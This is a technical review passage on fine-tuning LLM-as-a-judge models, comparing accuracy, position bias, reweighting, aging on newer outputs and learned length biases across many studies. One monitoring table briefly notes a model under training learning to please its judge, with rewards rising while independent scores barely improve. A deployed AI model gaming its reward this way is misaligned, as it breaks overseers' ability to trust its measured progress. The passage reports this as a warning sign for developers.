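The trained model kept its advantage on the closer pairs. Jung and An split the test pairs into thirds by the gap in click rate. In the third with the smallest gaps, the trained 0.6B model was right on 79.8% of pairs and Opus on 67.3%. In the third with the largest gaps, they were right on 87.1% and 77.5%. Both were less accurate on small gaps, as the log-odds model predicts, but the trained model led by 12.5 points there and by 9.6 on the largest gaps. However, even the smallest gaps had passed a significance test.

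Some of the untrained model's errors came from relying on the wrong cues. Readers tended to choose headlines without a question mark over headlines with one, and the correlation between having a question mark and winning was −0.17. The untrained 8B model tended to prefer headlines with a question mark (+0.08). Opus preferred headlines without one, but less than half as strongly as readers did (−0.07). A version of the 8B model fine-tuned on winners had almost exactly the same correlation as readers.

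The untrained model also favoured longer headlines somewhat more than readers did, and it avoided headlines with words like "not", though these did no worse with readers. It stopped avoiding them when Jung and An asked about click rates instead of which headline it would click, so the wording of the question seems to have caused this bias. It still preferred question marks under the new wording.

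### Consistency before and after training

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared six fine-tuned judges with their base models on the hard version of its test, in which one model wrote all six answers to each question. Pairs of these answers are much more like the ones in best-of-n selection. The table shows the share of pairs for which swapping the two answers changed the verdict.

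| Fine-tuned judge | Base model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | 49.0% |
| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | 75.7% |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 64.3% |
| Prometheus-7B-v2.0 | Mistral-7B | 76.5% | 59.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 44.0% |

Training reduced inconsistency in five of the six judges, by 21% to 35% in relative terms, and increased it by 10% in JudgeLRM-3B. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, but the number of verdicts that don't fit a single ranking limits how accurate a judge can be. For M-Prometheus-7B, training raised that limit from 59% to 73%. Its real accuracy could be well below the limit both before and after training, so it might have risen by more than 14 points, by less, or not at all.

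Some of the improvement may also come from calling fewer ties rather than from better judgment. A judge that picks at random changes its verdict on 67% of pairs if it can call ties, but on only 50% if it can't. Training that only stopped a judge from calling ties could therefore lower its rate of changed verdicts from the high 60s to about 50%, which is roughly what happened to M-Prometheus-3B.

JudgeLRM-3B got worse mainly on the "Focus" category and on factual questions, where its rate rose from 75.8% to 90.9%. Its results on mathematics barely changed. The paper attributes the decline to biases in the training data and suggests that a small model may be more likely to overfit them. The larger JudgeLRM-7B improved, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

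The starting model seems to matter at least as much as the training. Qwen3-4B, a newer small model with no special training for judging, changed its verdict on 38.8% of the same pairs, less often than any of the six fine-tuned judges.

### Fine-tuning against lighter methods

The headline study had thousands of labelled tests that all followed one standard, the clicks of one site's readers. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of mixing standards and using fewer labels. They collected pairs from 17 public sources, including JudgeBench, MT-Bench votes, Reddit votes and human ratings of summaries, and used 35,156 for training and 11,765 for testing.

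Their alternative to fine-tuning leaves the judge alone and changes only how its opinions add up. The judge first compares the two responses on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. A logistic regression then learns from the labels how much each attribute should count for each source:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(c + \sum_k w_k\, x_k\Big),$$

where $x_k$ records which response has more of attribute $k$, $w_k$ is the learned weight and $c$ is a constant. Cao and colleagues call this reweighting. Suppose that correctness has a weight of 0.9 and verbosity a weight of −0.4, and that response A is both more correct and wordier. With $x_k = 1$ for both and everything else equal, the log-odds are 0.5, so A has a 62% chance of winning.

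The researchers also tried a rubric prompt that lists the six attributes with the largest weights. For fine-tuning, they used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights fixed.

| Method | Training labels | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Reweighting | 544 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
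| Reweighting | 4,352 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 4,352 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Six-point rubric | 35,156 | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| Reweighting | 35,156 | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 35,156 | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |

With 256 labels per source, or 4,352 in all, fine-tuning helped little. It raised the smallest judge's accuracy by two points and lowered Llama 4 Scout's by two. Reweighting with the same labels improved all four judges. When all the available labels were used, fine-tuning was the best method for the three Qwen judges, but its gains of 5 to 9 points were far smaller than the gain of about 30 points in the headline study.

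The table leaves out the number of model calls that reweighting needs at run time. The judge compares the responses on each attribute in both orders, so 87 attributes take 174 calls per pair, while a fine-tuned judge needs one or two. Keeping only the six most important attributes cuts this to 12 calls and lowers accuracy by at most 1.4 points. But choosing those six took all the training labels and all 87 comparisons on every training pair. Reweighting therefore suits a developer who has few labels and few pairs to judge. For a reward model that runs millions of times, fine-tuning would use much less compute in the long run.

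### Creative writing

Two good stories on the same prompt are a natural example of outputs close in quality, and no answer key can settle which is better. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes from a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts. It paired stories on the same prompt when their upvotes differed by at least 25%. The winner had to be the later post, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. Stories from before 2023 gave 43,827 training pairs, and later ones gave 2,480 test pairs.

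The best trained judges agreed with the votes on 78% of test pairs. Among off-the-shelf judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73%, and small open-weight models reached 56–60%. The small models are the fairer comparison because the trained judges had only 1 to 12 billion parameters, and against them training raised accuracy by about 20 points. Size again made little difference among the judges that printed only a letter. Training them to explain the verdict before giving it, with explanations from GPT-4.1, lowered accuracy to 72%.

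*Beyond Correctness* (2025) is less encouraging, but it tests something different. Its 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese have human ratings, and the researchers removed texts with factual or grammatical faults. The reward models came from elsewhere and had no training on these ratings. Four that print a single score averaged 52.7%, and 14 off-the-shelf judges averaged 53.9%. (Two of the four score-only models have nearly identical English results in every genre, so one row may be a copying error.)

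The abstract reports 81.8% accuracy for reward models that reason before they answer, but that is the English score of the best of three such models. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5%. One good result out of three is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that such judgments require reasoning, especially since reasoning made the trained judges in *LitBench* worse. The texts were also only loosely matched for length. In English, the preferred texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so length could still help predict which text was preferred.

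Newer off-the-shelf judges haven't clearly improved on these pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran 526 of them in both orders. GPT-5.2 was right on 52.7%, GLM-5.1 on 59.1%, and the much smaller Qwen3-32B, with reasoning, on 63.9%. General ability doesn't seem to help a model predict what these particular annotators liked, and in that respect the task resembles predicting clicks.

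### Predicting which research idea works

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) uses pairs of different methods for the same goal, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, so its pairs are not near-identical. The label is the method that did better on most of at least three benchmarks. The answer isn't in the text, so the judge has to predict the result of an experiment.

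Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers and gave it a tool that searches for related work. On 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea came out after the model's training data ended, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77.0%. The same training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%. So this task required a capable base model, whereas a model with 0.6 billion parameters was enough for headlines. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from better reasoning and more recent knowledge of the field.

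On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system was right on 29, while majority votes of five expert researchers were right on 22. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system was right on 21. Both samples are too small to show much more than that the system probably beats guessing.

As in *LitBench*, training on explanations backfired. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% after training on only those samples of its own written reasoning that ended in the right verdict. Wen and colleagues think most of this reasoning was unsound, since the untrained model was so often wrong.

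### What a gain can consist of

A judge can score higher after training because position affects it less, because it has learned what the labellers reward, or because it has found surface cues that happen to predict the labels. These call for different decisions. A developer could get rid of position bias without training, by averaging over both orders. Knowledge of the labellers' criterion is useful for as long as the developer wants that criterion. A surface cue may fail as soon as the outputs change. Three tests help to tell them apart:

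| Source of the gain | Average both orders before and after training | Balance the cues in the test pairs | Give the untrained judge solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less position bias | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gap mostly remains |
| The labellers' criterion | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gap shrinks |
| Surface cues | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gap may shrink, if the examples show the cue |

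Reduced position bias can't explain the gain in Jung and An's study, because they averaged the untrained 8B model's log-odds over both orders, and it was still right on only 53.7% of pairs.

Other studies are less clear because the scoring rule alone can create a gain. When the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B was asked which of two headlines got more clicks, it gave the same answer in both orders on 53.4% of pairs. Jung and An report its accuracy as 33.2% if a changed verdict counts as wrong, 56.5% if it counts as half right, and 59.2% if the log-odds from the two orders are averaged. If training made this judge perfectly consistent but taught it nothing else, so that half of the unstable pairs ended up right, its score would rise by 23 points under the first rule and not at all under the second.

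Wen and colleagues used the strict rule, under which guessing scores 50% only if the judge is perfectly consistent, as with JudgeBench. They may therefore understate the untrained GPT-4.1's ability when they describe it as no better than guessing. Its accuracy in a single order was between 52% and 76%, depending on how many of its errors were verdicts that changed with the order. The trained model's was between 77% and 88.5%, so training could have raised single-order accuracy by as little as 1 point or as much as 37. GPT-3.5's rise to 53.7% is about what one would expect if it had learned little besides consistency.

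The results for the six fine-tuned judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* leave the same question open. In *JudgeLM*, swap augmentation raised position consistency by five points but agreement with the labels by less than one, which suggests that consistency can improve without much gain in accuracy.

Reweighting changes how much each difference counts in a judge's verdict but not what the judge detects. If reweighting alone raises accuracy, the judge was already detecting relevant differences but weighting them differently from the labellers. Across all 21 judges that Cao and colleagues tested, reweighting raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%.

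Apart from a set of RM-Bench pairs in which style revealed the answer, reweighting raised accuracy most where the labels record a preference. It added 16.5 points on the human votes from MT-Bench and 8.8 on the Reddit votes. On JudgeBench, where the label is the correct answer, accuracy fell by 2.4 points on average, and one of the strongest judges, Kimi-K3, dropped from 93.5% to 80.5%. A strong judge may already judge by correctness there, in which case a weighted sum of 87 impressions can make it less accurate. But reweighting added 7.8 points on another set with correctness labels, the right and wrong answers that Frick and colleagues collected.

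Some of the gain from reweighting may not come from the criterion. The method compares attributes in both orders, which by itself should weaken position bias. Some of the gain may also come from fewer ties or unreadable replies. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on the summaries rose from 33.7% to 61.1%, and since guessing would give 50%, many of its original verdicts were probably ties or unreadable.

Two results from the headline study support the same explanation. Ten solved examples gave Sonnet some information about what Upworthy's readers clicked, without changing the model, and closed about a third of its gap to the fine-tuned judge. Jung and An also fitted a logistic regression to the internal representations of the untrained 8B model. Its accuracy was 81.3%, about five-sixths of the way from the untrained model's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's. So the untrained model already contained the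 information needed to predict most of the clicks, but its answers didn't reflect it.

Most of the gain in these studies seems to come from making better use of differences that the model already registers. With near-duplicate pairs, a judge may instead miss the difference altogether, such as a leaflet that says 8 g where it should say 4 g. A large gain on headlines or stories is no evidence that training would fix this. Full fine-tuning gave the Qwen judges one to three points more than reweighting did. That extra gain could come from detecting differences better, but it could equally come from weighing attributes differently in different contexts, which reweighting can't do with one fixed set of weights.

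Some of the measured gain comes from surface cues, most clearly on the *RM-Bench* pairs that Cao and colleagues used. In all of these pairs, the correct response was short and plain and the wrong one was long and formatted. Reweighting raised average accuracy on them from 65.1% to 94.4%, with several judges close to 100%, although no judge had become better at finding the errors. Always picking the plainer response would do nearly as well. Excluding these pairs reduces the overall average gain from 5.5 points to 4.0.

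In Fein and colleagues' raw data, the longer story won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs from both the training and test sets until length no longer predicted the winner. When they trained a small model on a much larger set that had not been balanced this way, it mostly picked the longer story, and its accuracy levelled off at 70% on the balanced test. An unbalanced test would have overstated the model's ability by rewarding its preference for longer stories.

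Balancing works only for cues that the developer thinks of. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose hundreds of possible shortcuts by looking at which ideas their system preferred, then split the test set by each one. Across 289 shortcuts, the system averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where the cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it didn't. The 13-point gap suggests that the system relies partly on such cues, but they can't fully explain its accuracy, since it was still right on most pairs where they didn't help. Some of the gap may instead arise because an idea that works despite looking worse is harder to predict.

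On headlines, using word counts alone beats guessing by 19 points, compared with 36 for the fine-tuned 8B model. But the model doesn't seem to depend on any one obvious cue. Jung and An removed every training pair with a question mark, retrained the model with a regression on click rates, and tested it on pairs that had one. Accuracy was the same to within two points. Doing the same for numbers, quotations or first-person headlines made no clear difference either.

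It's also debatable whether a question mark counts as a surface cue here. If question marks do put readers off, then penalising them is part of the criterion. Upworthy's random assignment shows that a headline's wording affected its clicks, but not which part of the wording did. To find out whether the question mark mattered, someone would have to run the test again and change only that. Wherever collecting new labels is practical, researchers could similarly edit one feature, relabel the outputs, and check whether the labels and the judge's verdicts change in the same way.

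Written explanations allow another kind of check. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that a judge with only two possible verdicts will often be right for bad reasons, and that training on the winner alone rewards those reasons too. Their remedy uses a second model, trained on human critiques, to list the key points that a good explanation of each pair should contain. It then labels each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ points in those three groups, the explanation scores

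$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

During training, a judgment with the right verdict earns extra reward in proportion to its explanation's score, and one with the wrong verdict earns nothing. An explanation that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 0.67. On seven benchmarks, including *LitBench*, this method beat training on verdicts alone.

A developer could use the same score only as a test. If accuracy rises after training but the explanations cover no more of the points that people raise, surface cues are the more likely source of the gain. The test isn't conclusive, because a model's explanation may not describe what drove its verdict. The test also doesn't work for a judge that prints only a letter.

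## Where a fine-tuned judge stops working

Most of the gains in the previous section were on test pairs that closely resembled the training pairs. In regular use, a judge also receives outputs from newer models, unfamiliar questions, and prompts that require a different kind of verdict. How much accuracy it loses depends on which of these has changed.

### Outputs from newer and older models

To measure how a judge's performance changes as newer models replace older ones, Singh and colleagues divided the models that write the responses into an older and a newer group. On olympiad-style mathematics, the older models answered 17–26% of problems correctly, and the newer models answered 42–50%. The groups' release dates overlap slightly, so "newer" here also means stronger. They trained each judge on about 70,000 examples from one group and tested it on 2,500 pairs from each, using the same questions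 for both groups.

The table covers three base models and three ways of training: supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's judgments, DPO, and both losses together. The "old judge" learned from the older group's responses and the "new judge" from the newer group's. All figures are percentage-point differences in consistent accuracy.

| Base model | Training | Old judge: newer minus older responses | Newer responses: new minus old judge | Older responses: new minus old judge | Unseen minus training questions (old judge; new judge) |
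|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −2.1; −4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −4.5; −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −4.9; −5.9 |
| Ministral 8B | Supervised | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −2.1; +0.6 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −4.6; −5.5 |
| Ministral 8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −4.7; −6.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Supervised | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −4.7; −2.4 |
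| Mistral Small 24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −8.0; −9.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −5.5; −10.2 |

Every old judge scored lower on newer responses than on older ones, by 3.6 points on average. The three base models also scored lower on the newer responses before fine-tuning, by 3.5 points on average, so much of the loss may come from harder pairs rather than outdated training.

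The gain from retraining is a better measure of aging, because the old and new judges are tested on the same pairs. It was at most 2 points with supervised training alone and between 4.0 and 7.6 points when the training included DPO. The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to the 24B model and concludes that larger judges benefit more, but in its own figures that gain belongs to Ministral 8B and there is no clear trend with size.

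An outdated judge can still be far better than an untrained one. On newer responses, the 24B model scored 38.0% without training, 65.2% after training on older responses with both losses, and 71.1% after training on newer ones. Training on older responses therefore gave more than four-fifths of the gain from training on newer ones, though some of that gain may be greater consistency rather than better judgment.

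The retrained judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old ones on older responses, so a developer can replace an old judge without losing much accuracy on those responses. But two judges with the same accuracy can disagree on many pairs, so it would be a mistake to combine their win rates in one ranking.

Judges became outdated more slowly on a second data set, of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Old judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer responses, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions are less affected than mathematics. The training sets were also a seventh as large, so these judges may have gained less from fine-tuning and so had less to lose.

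### Continuing from the old judge

A developer can continue training the old judge on newer responses instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this on mathematics with DPO. The table shows consistent accuracy on the newer responses.

| Base model | Old judge | Old judge after continued training | New judge from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
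| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

In these scores, from the paper's appendix, training from scratch still beat continued training by 3.7 to 4.3 points. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the benefit of training from scratch "largely disappears" after continued training. That conclusion is based on small differences (3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points), but those are the gains of continued training over the old judge.

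Continued training might do better in a longer run. It made one pass through the new data, compared with three for training from scratch, and used a $\beta$ of 1, which holds the judge closer to its starting point than the usual 0.1. But with $\beta$ at 0.1, Ministral and Mistral were 1.7 and 3.0 points worse on newer responses than without continued training. Singh and colleagues didn't test a natural alternative, training from scratch on a mixture of old and new responses.

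### Unseen questions

Judges' scores often fell more with new questions than with new models. In 17 of the 18 comparisons on mathematics, judges scored lower on unseen questions than on new responses to their training questions. The best judge fell from 81.3% to 71.1%. On the multiple-choice questions, the losses ranged from 1.1 to 4.5 points.

The untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by no more than two points, so the unseen questions were not noticeably harder. The trained judges had probably memorized some of the answers to the training questions. A judge that has memorized that the answer to a problem is 42 can check the last line of each response without following the reasoning, but this helps only if it will keep marking the same questions.

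### Judges that act like classifiers

An earlier study, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025), found much larger failures when the task itself changed. It tested four early fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. Three had been trained to compare pairs, and the fourth, Prometheus, to score one answer at a time. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the labels.

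| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% |
| Prometheus-13B, comparing pairs | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% |

A change of format seems to have hurt these fine-tuned judges more than a change of data did. On its own test, Prometheus gave scores that correlated with the labels at 0.86, against 0.74 for GPT-4. It failed badly when it had to compare pairs, but did much better when it could score the two answers separately. Moving from one pairwise test to another did less harm, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

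JudgeLM and PandaLM also did not follow instructions to reason before giving a verdict, and kept to their old output format. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. When the prompt named a particular aspect to judge, such as factual accuracy, Auto-J's accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points on four of five data sets, but rose by 15 points on the fifth, a safety test.

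Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a text classifier with about a twentieth as many parameters as a 7B judge, on the same data. It could not generate text, but it scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82.4% for a language model with the same training. The two also agreed with each other much more than either agreed with GPT-4. This suggests that the language model's wider abilities contributed little on that test, but a similar score on familiar data doesn't show how it would behave elsewhere.

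On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the wrong answer has more superficial appeal, the four judges were right on 17–47% of pairs, while GPT-4 was right on 64–77%. A score well below 50% means that a judge is following a cue that favors the wrong answer. However, the study has no LLMBar scores for the base models, so the preference for superficial appeal may predate fine-tuning.

### Later judges on JudgeBench

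These judges were built on 2023 models that are weak by current standards, and were trained mostly to imitate labels or written judgments. Reinforcement learning could in principle preserve more general ability, because it trains the judge on its own reasoning instead of a teacher's. JudgeBench is a good test of this, since telling its right answers from its wrong ones requires working through hard problems.

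*JudgePanel* (2026) compared general-purpose models with newer fine-tuned judges, including some trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned judges did not consistently outperform the general-purpose models. CompassJudger2-7B gave the same verdict in both presentation orders on 75% of JudgeBench pairs, and gave the correct verdict in both orders on only 50% of all pairs. Its consistent verdicts were right about 66% of the time, compared with 95% on the easier RewardBench.

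The next table puts these results beside scores from earlier sections.

| Judge | Training for judging | JudgeBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 41% |
| Best 8B judge from *J1* | Reinforcement learning | 45% |
| CompassJudger2-7B | Supervised and reinforcement learning | 50% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Supervised and reinforcement learning | 56% |
| GPT-4o | None | 57% |
| o3-mini, high effort | None | 81% |
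| Kimi-K3 | None | 93.5% |

The table suggests that when a judge has to work out the right answer, a strong reasoning model is a better choice than a small fine-tuned judge. On headlines, the small fine-tuned judge was the better choice, because the hard part was knowing what readers clicked. The table doesn't show that training made any judge worse, because the scoring rules differ somewhat between studies and the strongest off-the-shelf judges are probably much larger than the fine-tuned ones.

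Gains on familiar data may also carry over only partly to other data. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tuned a judge that compares embeddings instead of generating text. Its accuracy rose from 62.3% to 76.4% on held-out examples of the kind used in training, but by only 6 points on JudgeBench, where it had been no better than chance before tuning.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can do better. *JudgePanel* used it to train its own judge, which beat every other model in the comparison, including models five times its size, on four benchmarks. So Huang and colleagues' conclusion is too broad for current judges. But none of these studies repeats the tests in which the early judges failed most clearly, such as switching from scoring answers to comparing pairs or asking about one aspect of an answer.

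### Outcomes the text can't predict

Jung and An also trained judges on three other kinds of audience behaviour. The tasks differed from choosing between two headlines:

- For likes, the judge saw one short video's title and category and decided whether its ratio of likes to views was in the platform's top or bottom quarter.
- For news clicks, it picked which of up to five headlines a particular reader had clicked.
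- For watch time, it saw the captions of two videos shown to the same person on the same day and picked the one that the person watched for longer.

The table compares Claude Sonnet, used off the shelf, with a fine-tuned 8B model.

| Task | Extra information | Chance | Claude Sonnet | Fine-tuned 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | None | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
| Likes | Description of four video frames | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |
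| News clicks | None | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| News clicks | Reader's previous clicks | 22% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Watch time | None | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Watch time | Viewer's profile and history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |

Training clearly helped with likes. In a preregistered test on 200 further videos, the fine-tuned model scored 78% with frame descriptions and Sonnet scored 58%. The title-only result is less impressive than it looks, because a simple model that used only length scored 68.6%. The paper calls this variable title length in one place and video length in another. When Jung and An trained and tested on videos matched for length, the fine-tuned model beat the length-only model by 15 points, so it had learned something besides length.

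On news clicks, adding the reader's history raised both models' accuracy by about nine points, far more than fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned model's small lead over Sonnet disappeared in a larger test with 3,000 new lists of headlines, where it scored 38.1% and Sonnet scored 38.6%.

Watch time shows a limit that more training pairs can't remove. Let $p$ be the probability that the first output wins, given everything in the text. The best possible judge picks the first output whenever $p$ is above one half, so its accuracy is the average of

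$$\max(p,\, 1-p).$$

If the captions never make either option more than 56% likely to be correct, no judge that sees only the captions can be right more than 56% of the time. Training can bring a judge only up to that limit. On the full 3,000 pairs, the fine-tuned 8B model scored 56.2% and a simple embedding classifier scored 55.2%, as one would expect if the captions held little information.

However, a poor result can also mean that the model did not learn to use a signal in its input. Adding the viewer's history raised Sonnet's accuracy on watch time by almost six points but hardly changed the fine-tuned model's, even though that model had seen such histories in training. Giving an off-the-shelf judge the same information is an easy way to check for this.

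This limit doesn't apply to near-duplicate pairs with a planted error, such as a wrong dose, because the difference that matters is in the text.

### Errors learned from the labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* gives three examples of faulty labels from the data behind JudgeLRM, the family of judges whose 3B version became less consistent after training:

- One question asks whether eating too many eggs can cause diarrhoea. A plain "no" scores 2 out of 10. A list of unrelated questions, with a correct answer buried near the end, scores 4.
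- Another asks for a title for an article. A suitable title scores 10, and so does a title followed by an unrelated poem and essay.
- A third prompt describes entering a mansion. A detailed description of the scene scores 7, and a two-sentence warning not to disturb the valuables scores 10.

The paper calls these human biases, but the scores come from *JudgeLM*'s training set, which GPT-4 labelled. The examples are also inconsistent, since the egg and title scores are too high for long, rambling answers, while the mansion score is higher for the shorter answer. Three examples can't show how common such errors are among 100,000 records, or whether they caused JudgeLRM-3B's decline.

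How a judge learns a consistent bias is clearer. Suppose the labels favour the longer answer in 70% of the pairs where the judge perceives no other difference. As with position, the training loss is lowest when length adds $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ to the log-odds of the longer answer. On a close pair with a perceived difference of 0.5, the judge would then be right 79% of the time when the better answer is longer and 41% when it is shorter. Without the bias, it would be right 62% of the time either way. Averaging over both orders would not remove this bias, just as it would not remove other preferences for style.

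A test can hide this problem if its labels come from the same source as the training labels, as with *JudgeLM*'s agreement with GPT-4. Reinforcement learning, used to train JudgeLRM, doesn't solve it if the reward depends on matching those labels, because the judge is then rewarded for a wrong verdict whenever the label is wrong.

An overall score can also hide a large learned bias. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) trained 4B judges for tasks involving images and compared their accuracy when the correct reasoning was shorter than the incorrect reasoning and when it was longer.

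| Judge | Correct reasoning is shorter | Correct reasoning is longer | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77% | 40% | 50.0% |
| Supervised training on open-source data | 98% | 6% | 50.8% |
| Supervised training for the paper's own judge | 97% | 16% | 57.0% |
| Reinforcement learning for the paper's own judge | 80% | 42% | 61.0% |

After supervised training on open-source data, the judge almost always picked the shorter reasoning, but its overall score rose slightly. The version trained with reinforcement learning had roughly the same length preference as the untrained model and a much better overall score. So reinforcement learning can avoid a bias that supervised training introduces, at least when the labels don't reward that bias.

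### Signs that a judge needs retraining

The most direct check is to label a sample of current pairs regularly and compare the judge's accuracy on them with its earlier results. The developer should also run the base model on the same pairs. If only the fine-tuned judge gets worse, its training is probably out of date. If both get worse by a similar amount, the pairs may have become harder or the labels noisier. Retraining might still help, as it did for Singh and colleagues, but the developer should test it on a small scale first.

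These samples have to be fairly large. For a judge with about 75% accuracy, the difference between two independent samples of 100 pairs has a margin of error of 12 points. Detecting a 3-point decline would take about 1,600 pairs in each sample, so small monthly samples would miss most losses of the size that Singh and colleagues found. Pooling several months would help, as would taking extra samples after a known change, such as a new model or subject.

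Some warning signs don't require labels:

| What to monitor | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Position consistency | It falls | The outputs have become closer in quality, or less like the training pairs |
| Share of verdicts for the first output | It moves away from 50% when the order is random | Position is deciding more pairs |
| Share of verdicts for the longer output | It changes without a change in the outputs' lengths | The judge is relying more or less on length |
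| Rewards during a model's training | They rise, but a separate judge sees little improvement | The model is learning to please its judge |

The pattern in the last row appeared in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where rewards from an untrained judge rose quickly while scores from a stronger judge showed only limited improvement. None of these signs proves that accuracy has fallen, and accuracy can fall without any of them appearing. When one appears, the developer should label more pairs and report accuracy separately for longer and shorter correct answers, for each subject, and for each model that wrote the outputs.

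Updating the judge may not restore its accuracy immediately. *PromptOps* (2026) tested judges that adapt by revising their prompts instead of their weights. After an abrupt change in the inputs, all 12 versions lost part of their advantage over a fixed prompt, and further revision only partly restored it. It therefore makes sense to compare the updated judge with the old one on freshly labelled pairs before switching, and to keep some of those pairs out of all future training.
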